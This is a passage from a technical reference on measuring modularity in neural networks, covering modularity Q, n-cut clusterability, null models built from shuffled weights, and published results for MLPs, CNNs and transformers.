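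*On the Complexity of Newman's Community Finding Approach* (2011) notes that multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves Q unchanged. Rescaling a single ReLU neuron changes both Q and the n-cut. The tenfold rescaling that raised the n-cut of the two streams from 0.2 to 0.31 lowers their Q from 0.4 to 0.22. The fraction of weight inside the streams is still 0.9, but the first stream now has 80% of the volume, so random rewiring would put more weight inside the streams than before.

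### Directed graphs

In a recurrent network, the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ can differ from the one back, and a neuron can send much more weight than it receives. The directed form of Q gives each neuron two degrees:

$$Q_{\text{dir}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{d_i^{\text{out}}d_j^{\text{in}}}{m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used a directed form of Q for their two recurrent modules. If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules is present, this form reduces to $Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$. At Q = 0.4, a tenth of the connections cross between modules, the same proportion as in the six-neuron network.

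The alternative is to ignore direction by adding the matrix of absolute weights to its transpose. Newman and Girvan found this adequate in many cases, such as a food web, where it matters which species interact but not which eats which. If group $g$ sends a share $o_g$ of all the weight and receives a share $r_g$, ignoring direction lowers Q by $\sum_g (o_g - r_g)^2/4$. The two forms agree when every group sends as much weight as it receives. If one of two groups sends 70% of the weight and receives 30%, the two scores differ by 0.08. The directed form is therefore the better choice for recurrent networks with separate sending and receiving groups.

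Adding direction does not solve a more serious problem with feedforward networks, which is that in the null model a rewired edge can join two neurons in the same layer, or an input directly to an output. The real architecture forbids such edges, so a block of adjacent layers always contains more weight than the null model predicts. As a result, if all the weights in the digit classifier had the same size, the cut between the first and second hidden layers, which has a low n-cut, would also have a Q of 0.32, or 0.34 with the directed form. Both values are above the usual threshold for community structure.

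The form of $Q$ that suits an MLP uses a null model that rewires each weight matrix separately, so that every edge still connects the same two layers. The expected strength between neuron $i$ in one layer and neuron $j$ in the next is then $d_i^{\text{out}}d_j^{\text{in}}/m_\ell$, where $m_\ell$ is the total weight between those layers. Under this null model, the uniform network has $Q = 0$ for every partition.

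### Signed graphs

A further variant keeps the signs of the weights. It computes one score, $Q^+$, from the positive weights and another, $Q^-$, from the negative ones, and subtracts the second from the first. *Mesoscopic analysis of networks* (2011) describes the positive weights as tending to form communities and the negative ones as tending to destroy them, and lets each part contribute in proportion to its total strength:

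$$Q_{\text{signed}} = \frac{m^+Q^+ - m^-Q^-}{m^+ + m^-}$$

This makes sense for friendships and hostilities, or for correlations between activations. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, applied a signed Q to correlations in the language models GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and found that the neurons with the most influence on rare words were no more clustered than random groups. The study is a short preprint that covers a small set of neurons, and it measured their activity rather than the connections between them.

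Negative weights in a weight matrix carry information just as positive ones do. If the weights across the streams of the six-neuron network were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the signed score would be 0.5, the maximum for two equal groups with no contact, even though each stream still affects the other. Liu's version would give 1.0 because it divides the positive and negative parts by their own totals.

In a tanh network the signed score is not well defined, because flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden neuron, along with its bias, changes the score but not the network's function. Doing this to one hidden neuron of the six-neuron network lowers the signed Q of the streams from 0.4 to 0, while Q computed from absolute weights stays at 0.4. Absolute weights are the right choice for measuring how much two parts of a network communicate. The signed score suits the narrower question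 of whether groups excite themselves and inhibit each other.

### Searching for the partition with the highest Q

As with the n-cut, finding the best partition takes a search. Greedy merging, which Clauset, Newman and Moore published in 2004, does for Q what *GANC* does for the n-cut. Starting from single neurons, it keeps merging the two groups whose merger raises Q the most, and stops when no merger raises it. The gain from merging $X$ and $Y$ is

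$$\Delta Q = \frac{W(X,Y)}{m} - \frac{\text{vol}(X)\,\text{vol}(Y)}{2m^2}$$

which is positive when the groups share more weight than random rewiring would give them. In the six-neuron network, Q starts at −0.19. Joining each input to its strongest hidden neuron adds 0.16 per merger, and attaching each output adds 0.13, which brings Q to 0.4. Merging the two streams would then lower Q by 0.4, so the algorithm stops there.

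The Louvain algorithm (Blondel and co-authors, 2008) takes each neuron in turn and puts it in whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. When no move helps, it collapses every group into a single node and starts again on the smaller graph. A neuron that held a group together can move away, leaving two pieces with no connection between them. The Leiden algorithm (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2019) adds a step that can split groups before the collapse, and guarantees that every group it returns is connected. This makes Leiden preferable for weight graphs, since the results of removing a "module" made of two unconnected pieces would be confusing.

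One can also search for a high Q with a spectral method similar to the one for the n-cut. Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* showed how to do this using the eigenvectors of the matrix with entries $A_{ij} - d_id_j/2m$.

Unlike the usual form of spectral clustering, these methods don't need the number of groups in advance. But *Community detection in graphs* lists greedy merging and Louvain among the fast techniques that do not find good optima, and describes the more accurate techniques as computationally demanding. The Q an algorithm reports is therefore a lower bound on the highest possible Q.

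### Small modules disappear in large networks

Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007) that the grouping with the highest Q can merge modules that are plainly separate. Their example is a ring of 30 cliques (groups in which every node connects to every other), with five nodes in each clique and a single edge between neighbouring cliques. Treating each clique as its own group gives Q = 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 0.888.

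This follows from the formula for $\Delta Q$, by which merging two groups raises $Q$ whenever they share more weight than expected under the null model. In a large network, the expected weight between any two small groups is very low. In the ring, it is 0.73 of an edge between neighbouring cliques, so one real edge is enough to merge them. In general, two modules joined by a single edge can be merged when each has fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal edges, where $L$ is the number of edges in the network. Modules with more connections to their surroundings can be merged even when they have up to $L/4$ internal edges.

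For a digit classifier pruned to 40,000 connections of similar strength, $\sqrt{L/2}$ is about 140, roughly the number of connections from 12 neurons that all feed the same 12 others. Maximising Q could merge a circuit with fewer connections than this into a neighbouring one, so a large group it finds may be several modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend looking inside every group, for example by maximising Q again within it.

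Strong weights inside modules reduce the effect of the resolution limit, and *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) derives more positive results for weighted edges. In the ring, the 30 cliques become the better partition once their internal edges are more than 1.4 times as strong as the edges between them. Reducing a weight matrix to present and absent connections loses this advantage.

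Another approach multiplies the expected term in Q by an adjustable number, the resolution parameter. *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* treats ordinary Q as the case where this number is 1. Raising it produces smaller groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that low values merge small groups and high values split large ones. When group sizes vary widely, no single value avoids both errors. There is no reason to expect the modules in a neural network to be similar in size, so this problem limits how much tuning the parameter can help.

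### High Q without modules

Guimerà and co-authors showed in 2004 that random graphs, which have no built-in groups, can have partitions with high Q. Connections in a random graph are uneven by chance, and a search over all partitions finds the one where this unevenness gives the highest Q. Fortunato and Barthélemy conclude that a value of Q is meaningful only when compared with the value for random graphs of the same size.

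Sparse graphs are the most prone to having a high Q without distinct modules. In a ring of 10,000 neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, no stretch differs from any other. Cutting the ring into 100 equal arcs still gives Q = 0.98, because only 100 of the 10,000 edges run between arcs. Pruning a network can therefore raise its highest Q simply by removing connections, so a pruned network needs to be compared with equally sparse random networks.

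### Many partitions with nearly the same Q

Good, de Montjoye and Clauset reported in 2010 that a network typically has very many partitions with Q close to the maximum, and that these partitions can differ substantially. In the ring of 30 cliques, for example, merging any one pair of neighbouring cliques raises Q by 0.0008, and there are more than 1.8 million ways to choose which non-overlapping pairs to merge, including merging none. All these partitions have a Q between 0.876 and 0.888.

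Two runs of Louvain on the same weight matrix with different random seeds may return nearly the same Q but put many neurons in different groups. Keeping the best of many runs, as Liu did with 100, improves the score but doesn't make the groups more certain. Before switching off a group to find out what it does, a researcher should check how many of its neurons stay together across runs.

### Q in recent work on recurrent networks

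Recent papers use the name Q for different calculations. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) added the matrix of absolute recurrent weights to its transpose and computed the weighted, undirected Q. They scored two equal-sized groups fixed before training instead of searching for a partition. Q averaged 0.114 on a memory task. If the two groups had equal volume, about 39% of the weight ran between them, compared with 50% if the network had no division.

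Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, kept only the strongest 10% of the recurrent weights, treated them as unweighted and undirected, and maximised Q by greedy merging. They report a Q of about 0.4 to 0.5 for their most modular networks and about 0.1 for their least modular. Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, studied recurrent spiking networks. They used the weighted Q for the trained networks and the unweighted Q after removing the longest connections, with a random matrix as the baseline. Their formula gives each neuron one degree, without separating incoming from outgoing connections.

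The 0.114 of Tomoda and colleagues and the 0.4 to 0.5 of Shakiba and colleagues are weak evidence of which networks are more modular. A score for groups fixed in advance averages about zero when the wiring is unrelated to them, whereas a maximised score is positive even for random wiring. Limiting the groups to two also caps Q at 0.5, and discarding nine tenths of the weights makes a graph sparser, which by itself tends to raise the maximum Q.

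## Deciding whether a network is more clusterable than chance

Sparse random graphs can have a high Q, so a high Q alone is not evidence of modules. *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane* (2021) cites a proof that a large random graph with three edges at every node almost certainly has a partition with a Q between 2/3 and 0.8.

The n-cut has the same weakness. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, and accuracy stayed at 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. Pruning still lowered the networks' n-cut from about 10.3 to 9.3, and a researcher who saw only that drop could mistake it for a sign of modules. To avoid this mistake, researchers compare the trained network with a null model, a set of random networks that share some of its properties. The comparison depends heavily on which properties they share.

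### Three null models

The simplest null model is a set of untrained networks with the same architecture and randomly initialised weights. Comparing against it shows that the n-cut has changed but not why, because training and pruning alter the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement. Networks trained on random images have an n-cut a full point lower than that of the untrained networks.

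Layerwise shuffling controls for weight sizes by moving the weights of each matrix in the trained network to random positions within that matrix, so each layer keeps its sparsity and its set of weights. For a CNN, Filan and colleagues instead shuffle the edges of the graph, which keeps each filter slice intact but attaches it to a random pair of channels. The pruned networks trained on random images had an average n-cut of 9.34, against 9.33 for their shuffles, so sparsity accounts for the whole drop in n-cut. Absolute clusterability is the n-cut itself, and relative clusterability is how it compares with the n-cuts of the layerwise shuffles.

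A stricter version shuffles only the non-zero weights and leaves the zeros where pruning put them. This preserves the topology, meaning which neurons are connected. If a network is more clusterable than its layerwise shuffles but not than these, its topology is enough to explain its clusterability, without the sizes of the remaining weights.

Neither kind of shuffle preserves the neurons' degrees. For example, the corner pixels in images of handwritten digits are nearly always black, so an L1 penalty drives their weights to zero, but shuffling then gives them as much weight as the central pixels. The null model behind Q keeps degrees fixed, and *When are networks truly modular?* also proposes comparing a network with a randomised one that has the same degree distribution. Filan and colleagues did not test against shuffles of that kind.

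A null model that suits a network's wiring may not suit other graphs. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) applies Q to a matrix of similarities between neurons and questions whether random connection is the right baseline there. One reason for doubt is that two neurons that both closely resemble a third must also resemble each other, which random rewiring ignores.

### The p-value and the Z-score

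Filan and colleagues make 50 shuffles of each trained network, run the same clustering algorithm on all of them, and compute two numbers. The p-value estimates how often a shuffle would score as low as the trained network by chance. If $r$ of $n$ shuffles do so, then

$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

The added ones count the trained network as one of the samples. With 50 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, which a network gets if it is more clusterable than every shuffle. That is modest evidence from a single network. If five separately trained networks are each more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffles, the evidence is much stronger, because the chance of that is about one in 345 million if the shuffles are the right null model. The test is one-sided, so a network that is less clusterable than all its shuffles gets a p-value of 1.

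The Z-score is the number of standard deviations between the trained network's n-cut and the mean of the shuffles:

$$Z = \frac{\text{n-cut} - \mu_{\text{shuffles}}}{\sigma_{\text{shuffles}}}$$

A negative Z-score means that the network is more clusterable than its average shuffle. The Z-score can keep growing in magnitude after the p-value has reached its limit, but it does not measure the size of the effect. Two ImageNet networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, are each more clusterable than all 100 of their shuffles, so both have a p-value of 0.01. The n-cut of ResNet-18 is 7% below the mean of its shuffles, and its Z-score is about −2. The n-cut of ResNet-50 is only 1.4% below the mean, but its shuffles vary so little that its Z-score is about −60.

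Z-scores also have their usual meaning only if the scores of the shuffled networks are normally distributed. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study that Filan and colleagues replaced with their 2021 paper, found that they often are not. Some distributions had two peaks and others had long right tails, and the paper does not establish why.

The 2020 version used 320 shuffles, which should allow p-values as low as 0.003. However, the p-values it lists for individual networks are 0.034, 0.065, 0.097, 0.128 and so on, which correspond to 10, 20, 30 and 40 shuffles scoring as low as the network, with no counts in between. One possible explanation is that the 320 samples were 32 distinct shuffles, each counted ten times. The lowest possible p-value would then be 1/33, or about 0.03. The paper does not mention the pattern, and this explanation is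 only an inference from the printed values.

The six-neuron network is small enough to check every shuffle by hand. Each of its two weight matrices has two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1, which can be arranged in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 layerwise placements. Four of them keep two separate streams from input to output, with an n-cut of 0.2. Two others also reach 0.2, but they split the network into an input half and an output half, because both strong input weights lead to one hidden neuron and both strong output weights leave from the other. No placement has a lower n-cut. The exact p-value of the original network is therefore 6/36, or 0.17, so its two streams are plausible clusters but not statistically significant.

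Clean streams become much less likely to arise by chance as a network grows. With four neurons per layer and two blocks of strong weights in each matrix, only 108 of about 166 million placements of the strong weights keep two clean streams. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain clean streams in any network of practical size.

### How the verdict depends on the null model

The most extreme case in the data comes from MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained on MNIST with an L1 penalty and then pruned. Their average n-cut was 10.06, close to the 10.2 to 10.4 of untrained MLPs. But shuffled versions of the trained networks averaged 2.72, with a standard deviation of 0.33, which puts the trained networks about 22 standard deviations above their shuffles. On average, 84% of a cluster's weight left it in the trained networks, compared with 23% in the shuffled ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the n-cuts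 were 9.94 for the trained networks and 4.59 for the shuffled ones.

Shuffling the weights into random positions can produce scores like these without producing useful modules, as the next part explains. Taken at face value, the scores would mean that shuffling made the networks far more modular than training did, which is hard to believe.

Layerwise and non-zero shuffles can also disagree in less extreme cases. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports both tests for each network, using four clusters. All ten pruned networks trained on Fashion-MNIST without dropout beat every layerwise shuffle, but none beat every non-zero shuffle. Their p-values against non-zero shuffles ranged from 0.03 to 0.25, although each network was still more clusterable than the average non-zero shuffle. On MNIST, seven of ten networks beat all the shuffles in each test, but they were not the same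 seven. One network had p-values of 0.003 for layerwise shuffles and 0.13 for non-zero shuffles, while another had 0.065 and 0.003.

Comparing the two kinds of shuffle also helps show where the clusterability comes from. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout, the average n-cut was 1.73, against 1.79 for non-zero shuffles and 2.02 for layerwise shuffles. About three quarters of the gap between the trained networks and their layerwise shuffles thus comes from which connections survive pruning, and the rest from the sizes of their weights. Filan and colleagues write that their networks are in all cases more clusterable than expected from their topology. That holds for the averages in the 2020 version, but the evidence for individual networks is mixed.

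### Small detached groups

Low n-cuts in shuffled networks probably come from small groups of neurons that are nearly disconnected from the rest. An L1 penalty leaves a few large weights and many tiny ones. In a trained network, the large weights have to form paths from input to output, because a hidden neuron that receives a strong signal and passes nothing on adds to the penalty without improving the output. Shuffling breaks these paths. A large weight can then land between two neurons whose other weights are all tiny, and such a pair adds little to the n-cut when treated as a cluster. For example, if the weight between two neurons is 1 and their other weights add up to 0.1, only 0.1/2.1, or about 5%, of the pair's weight leaves it.

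An n-cut of 2.72 with 12 clusters can come from eleven small clusters, each with about a quarter of its weight on connections to other clusters, and one large cluster containing everything else. Filan and colleagues don't explain why the shuffled networks score low, and this explanation has not been tested directly. Counting the neurons in each cluster of the shuffled networks could test it.

Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, studied small trees of nodes connected to the rest of a graph by one edge. A tree of $g$ nodes has $g-1$ internal edges, so its volume is $2g-1$ and the share of its weight that leaves is $1/(2g-1)$, or 9% for six nodes. They proved that in a broad class of sparse random graphs, the expected number of such trees grows in proportion to the size of the graph. These trees arise by chance, but they produce so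 many small eigenvalues that spectral clustering can miss a real division in the middle of the graph.

They also tested this on 37 real networks by clustering with half of the edges and scoring the clusters on the other half. Ordinary spectral clustering tended to split off sets of a few hundred nodes or fewer. Some of these sets had no internal edges in the held-out half, so the clustering had fitted noise.

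Their remedy is to add a weak edge of weight $\tau/N$ between every pair of the $N$ nodes before clustering, with $\tau$ set to the average degree. If the average degree is 4, the share of weight leaving the six-node tree rises from 9% to 71%, while the share leaving a cluster that contains half of the graph rises only from 20% to 35%. The large cluster then looks better than the tree. Filan and colleagues ran the algorithm without this correction on both trained and shuffled networks.

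Shuffled networks can score far below untrained ones even without an L1 penalty. VGG networks, which are larger CNNs, had an average n-cut of 8.2 after training on the CIFAR-10 photographs with no regularisation. Their shuffles averaged 3.8, while untrained VGG networks score about 8.5. With an L1 penalty and pruning, the shuffles averaged 0.74. When shuffles score this far below untrained networks, it is worth checking the shuffles' cluster sizes before concluding that a trained network is unusually tangled.

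Trained networks can have detached groups too, so Filan and colleagues retrained the L2 networks whose n-cut was near zero. They describe no similar filter for the shuffles. The comparison therefore excludes trained networks with detached groups but keeps shuffles that have them, which biases it against finding that L2 networks are clusterable.

Reporting the cluster sizes would reveal both problems. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* partly accounted for size in its lesion experiments, counting a group as important only if it held at least 5% of its layer's neurons.

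### Cuts by depth

The cheap cut between early and late layers can hide parallel streams. The following calculation is this reference's own. Take a network with five weight matrices, each with the same total weight $M$, and put the boundary in the middle. Each half then contains two whole matrices, which count twice in its volume, and one end of the matrix on the boundary. The volume of each half is $5M$ and the cut is $M$, so

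$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{M}{5M} + \frac{M}{5M} = 0.4$$

Now suppose that the same network also has two parallel streams of equal size, and that a share $c$ of the weight crosses between them. Their n-cut is $2c$, which is below the depth cut's 0.4 only if $c$ is below 20%. If a quarter of the weight crosses, the streams have an n-cut of 0.5, which is higher than the depth cut's even though the streams are much more separate than expected by chance. For an odd number $L$ of equal matrices, the depth cut has an n-cut of $2/L$, so the streams have the lower n-cut only if $c$ is below $1/L$, a threshold that falls as layers are added.

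The pruned MNIST networks of Filan and colleagues had n-cuts of about 0.33 with two clusters. Splitting them into parallel streams would give a lower n-cut only if the streams lost less than about 17% of their weight to each other. None of the 40 networks they tested with two clusters, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles. This is not evidence that the networks lack parallel streams, because the shuffled networks can also be split by depth with a low n-cut.

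The result was different in the 2020 version for networks trained on shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 images, where nine out of ten beat all their shuffles with two clusters. For networks without dropout, the gap was small, at 0.306 against 0.313. Such a gap could also arise without streams. The boundary between clusters can run through a hidden layer, with each neuron grouped with the side it connects to more strongly, and this lowers the n-cut when some neurons have much more weight on one side than on the other. Telling the cases apart would require checking which layers each cluster's neurons are in.

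The form of Q that rewires each weight matrix separately avoids the problem. Under this form, the depth cut scores 0, and the split into streams scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 when a quarter of the weight crosses between them.

### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

Rescaling a ReLU neuron in the six-neuron network raised the network's n-cut from 0.20 to about 0.31 (this reference's own calculation) without changing its outputs. Shuffling the weights does not cancel this effect. It spreads the neuron's enlarged weights over other neurons, which changes the null model as well.

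The normalisation that Filan and colleagues used during training solves this problem. It goes through the hidden layers in order, rescales each neuron's incoming weights and bias from their original L2 norm $x$ to a norm of $\sqrt{2}$, and multiplies the neuron's outgoing weights by $x/\sqrt{2}$ to compensate. Applied to the six-neuron network, this gives the same graph whether or not the neuron was rescaled first, and the n-cut of the streams is 0.20 in both cases.

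The procedure is still arbitrary in one respect, because it moves the scale it removes from the hidden layers into the last weight matrix. Suppose a network has four hidden layers and the incoming weights of every hidden neuron have a norm of $2\sqrt{2}$, twice the target. Ignoring biases, the corrections double from layer to layer, and the last matrix becomes 16 times as large. That matrix then makes up much more of the total weight, so how well it splits has more influence on the n-cut. Normalisation therefore gives equivalent networks the same score, but it does not give each layer equal influence on that score.

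Training with a weight penalty also partly fixes each neuron's scale. Of all the ways to rescale a neuron, the sum of squared weights is smallest when its incoming and outgoing weights have equal L2 norms, and the sum of absolute weights is smallest when they have equal L1 norms. Normalising before clustering therefore matters more for networks trained without a penalty.

### The number of clusters

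The choice of $k$ changes the n-cut and the share of weight that leaves a cluster, and it sometimes changes whether a network counts as more clusterable than chance. The table gives the averages that Filan and colleagues reported for pruned MNIST networks trained without dropout. The row for 12 clusters comes from a separate experiment with five networks and 50 shuffles of each, and the other rows come from ten networks and 320 shuffles.

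| Clusters | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled | Networks that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 16.7% | 16.5% | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 50.0% | 51.1% | 7 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 65.1% | 67.3% | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 71.4% | 74.0% | 10 of 10 |
| 12 | 8.880 | 9.183 | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |

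The result stays the same with seven or more clusters, and Filan and colleagues conjecture that it holds for any number that is neither too small nor comparable to the number of neurons. The table also shows that a reliable difference can be small. With 12 clusters, every network was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions, yet 74.0% of the weight still left the average cluster, compared with 76.5% after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

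Researchers who try several values of $k$ and report the one with the lowest p-value need to do the same for each shuffle. Otherwise the trained network has more chances to look unusual than each shuffle does.

### Transformers

For a transformer, it is unclear which graph to cluster, because neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream. The dimensions of that stream are a poor choice of nodes, since a change of basis can mix them without changing what the network computes, at least if one ignores normalisation. A fixed edge strength also cannot represent attention, because the amount of information a head moves between two positions depends on the text.

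Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, built a graph from the weights by treating attention heads, neurons and the input and output matrices as nodes. Each component reads from certain directions of the residual stream and writes to others. If $W$ is the matrix with which one component writes and $R$ the matrix with which a later one reads, the strength of the edge between them is

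$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ is 0 when the reader picks up nothing that the writer produces. Unlike the absolute weights in an MLP's graph, it does not change when a component's reading or writing matrix is multiplied by a constant.

The null model randomly rotates one component's directions relative to the other's, which makes the average of $C^2$ exactly $1/d$ in a stream with $d$ dimensions. Untrained models match this well: only 2–3% of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations above the average, and as few lie that far below. In the trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, 47% of pairs lie that far above the average, so the null model is of little use for picking out exceptional pairs.

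Wang therefore compared each pair with other trained pairs of the same type and the same distance in layers, and limited the expected share of false positives to 5%. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible edges between heads. The Louvain algorithm divided them into five communities, which were stable across ten random seeds and each spanned at least eight of the 12 layers. The communities did not simply split the network by depth, plausibly because the residual stream links distant layers directly and because comparing pairs at equal distances removes any general advantage of nearby layers. But this null model tests one edge at a time. Testing whether the communities are more separate than those of a random graph with as many edges would require a null model for the whole graph.

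A graph can also be built from the network's activity. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran ten million prompts through the language model Llama-3.1-8B and recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction. Neurons that are influential on most prompts would often appear together by chance, so they weighted each edge by a Z-score that measures how far the pair's number of joint appearances exceeds what the two neurons' individual frequencies predict. They kept only edges with a Z-score of at least 8.

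They also found no single resolution that suited every mechanism, which is the same kind of problem as choosing $k$. They ran the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions, pooled the resulting groups, and tested them by switching off neurons on another ten million prompts. Pooling avoids having to choose one correct partition, but the pooled groups overlap, so they do not form a partition whose n-cut or Q could be calculated.

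## What the measures show for dense and pruned networks

Most of what researchers know about the clusterability of ordinarily trained networks comes from Filan and colleagues, who computed the n-cut with 12 clusters for image classifiers of several sizes. Many became more clusterable during training, by an amount that depended on the architecture, the regularisation and, most of all, pruning. Even in the most clusterable of their ordinary digit classifiers, about 70% of a cluster's connection weight went to neurons in other clusters.

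### Multilayer perceptrons

Filan and colleagues trained the MLPs, which had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, for 20 epochs (passes through the training images), then for 20 more while pruning raised the share of zero weights from 50% to 90%. They did this five times for each of four settings: no regularisation, dropout, an L1 penalty and an L2 penalty. They measured each network just before pruning and again at the end, comparing it each time with 50 layerwise shuffles of its weights. The table gives their MNIST averages for networks without a weight penalty, with each n-cut divided by 12 to give the share of weight that leaves a cluster.

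| Network | N-cut | Share leaving | N-cut, shuffled | Share leaving, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2 to 10.4 | 85–87% | – | – |
| Trained | 10.02 | 83.5% | 10.17 | 84.7% |
| Trained with dropout | 9.97 | 83.1% | 10.30 | 85.8% |
| Trained and pruned | 8.88 | 74.0% | 9.18 | 76.5% |
| Trained with dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 69.6% | 9.25 | 77.1% |

Each of these networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles, as did the matching networks for Fashion-MNIST. "More clusterable than chance" refers here only to this ranking, and the differences are small. Even with dropout and pruning, which gave the widest gap, the average cluster keeps only 30% of its weight inside, compared with 23% in a shuffled copy. Studying one of these clusters alone would therefore leave out more than two thirds of the weight attached to it.

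Sparsity explains most of the fall from about 10.3 to 8.88. The networks trained on random pixels, which learned nothing, also dropped, to 9.3, when pruned. In the MNIST networks, only the last 0.3 or so reflects where the weights ended up after training. Dropout triples this to 0.9. It has about the same effect on Fashion-MNIST (8.11 against 9.13 for the shuffled networks).

The weight penalties had less regular effects. With an L2 penalty, three of the five pruned networks on each dataset had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, after retraining to remove networks with near-zero n-cuts. With an L1 penalty none did, because the shuffles had implausibly low n-cuts.

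More clusterable networks were not more accurate. The pruned MNIST networks classified 98.4% of the test digits correctly without dropout and 97.9% with it. This fits the argument of Clune, Mouret and Lipson that selecting for performance alone does not favour modular networks.

### How much of the score comes from the network's shape

The n-cut of an untrained network depends almost entirely on its layers. The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose that every weight in the MLP has the same size, and cut the network between the first and second hidden layers. The early part keeps 86% of its weight inside and the late part 80%. Now slice each part into six strips, each with a sixth of every layer in that part. Only one in six of a neuron's partners within its part is in its own strip, so each strip keeps a sixth of the share that its part kept. Added over the six strips, the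 sixths make up the part's share again. For $k$ clusters made in this way from blocks of adjacent layers,

$$\text{n-cut} = k - \sum_b s_b$$

where $s_b$ is the share of its weight that block $b$ keeps inside. For the MLP this is 12 − 0.86 − 0.80 = 10.34, in the middle of the measured range of 10.2 to 10.4. The strips are arbitrary, so a network with no structure beyond its layers already scores what the untrained networks score.

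The formula also works for the two convolutional architectures that Filan and colleagues trained themselves. Their small CNN has three layers of 64 channels. It is too shallow for cutting by depth to help, so it forms a single block with $s = 1$ and an n-cut of 11. The measured range is 10.90 to 10.95. Their larger network is a version of VGG-16 with 13 convolutional layers. If the 12 sets of weights between those layers had equal totals, six blocks of adjacent layers would give an n-cut of about 8.5. The measured range is 8.45 to 8.63.

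A deep network therefore has a lower n-cut than a shallow one even before training. Comparing a perceptron's 8.9 with a VGG's 8.2 doesn't show which network training has made more modular, because that requires comparing each with networks of the same shape.

### Convolutional networks

The result for perceptrons mostly does not carry over to small CNNs. Without a weight penalty, only 3 of 20 unpruned CNNs were more clusterable than all their shuffles. After pruning, none of the 40 were, across all settings and both datasets. Pruned MNIST networks without regularisation had an average n-cut of 10.46, compared with 10.03 for their shuffles, so training had spread the weight across groups slightly more evenly than chance would.

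Before pruning, CNNs trained with an L2 penalty had an average n-cut of 8.05 on MNIST, far below the 10.25 of their shuffles, and all ten networks on the two datasets beat every shuffle. After pruning, the MNIST average rose to 10.75 and none of the ten beat their shuffles. It is odd that removing 90% of the connections should make a network harder to divide. Perhaps the penalty had shrunk the weights of some barely used channels until they were effectively detached, as seems to have happened in the L2 perceptrons. Pruning would then remove those channels from the graph, along with the low-cut clusters they formed. Nobody has tested this, but Filan and colleagues conclude that L1 and L2 penalties sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable" networks.

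The VGG networks, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles only with both dropout and pruning. Under those conditions, the average n-cut was 6.34, against 7.98 for the shuffles, and all five networks beat every shuffle. This means that 53% of the average cluster's weight went to other clusters, compared with 66% after shuffling. Adding an L2 penalty to dropout gave nearly the same result, with four of the five networks beating every shuffle. Of the other 40 measurements, before or after pruning, only one was below all its shuffles. Filan and colleagues note that dropout is standard practice for such networks but pruning is not, so a VGG trained in the usual way would not count as clusterable by this test.

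They also downloaded six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, and compared each with 100 shuffles.

| Network | N-cut | N-cut, shuffled | Share leaving | Share leaving, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
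| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Five of the six networks were more clusterable than all 100 of their shuffles, and Inception-V3 was more clusterable than 99. This is more encouraging than the result for VGGs on CIFAR-10, since nobody had pruned these networks to make them clusterable. But the set contains only one copy of each network, so we can't tell how much the gap between a network and its shuffles varies across training runs.

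Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut and is the only network that looks modular in absolute terms. Filan and colleagues attribute its low score to its architecture, which consists of blocks with several parallel branches. The shuffles support this explanation, since a network with the same branches but randomly placed weights scores almost as low, and training lowered the n-cut by about a quarter of a percentage point.

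### What makes a network clusterable

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with tasks that seemed to require parallel computation.

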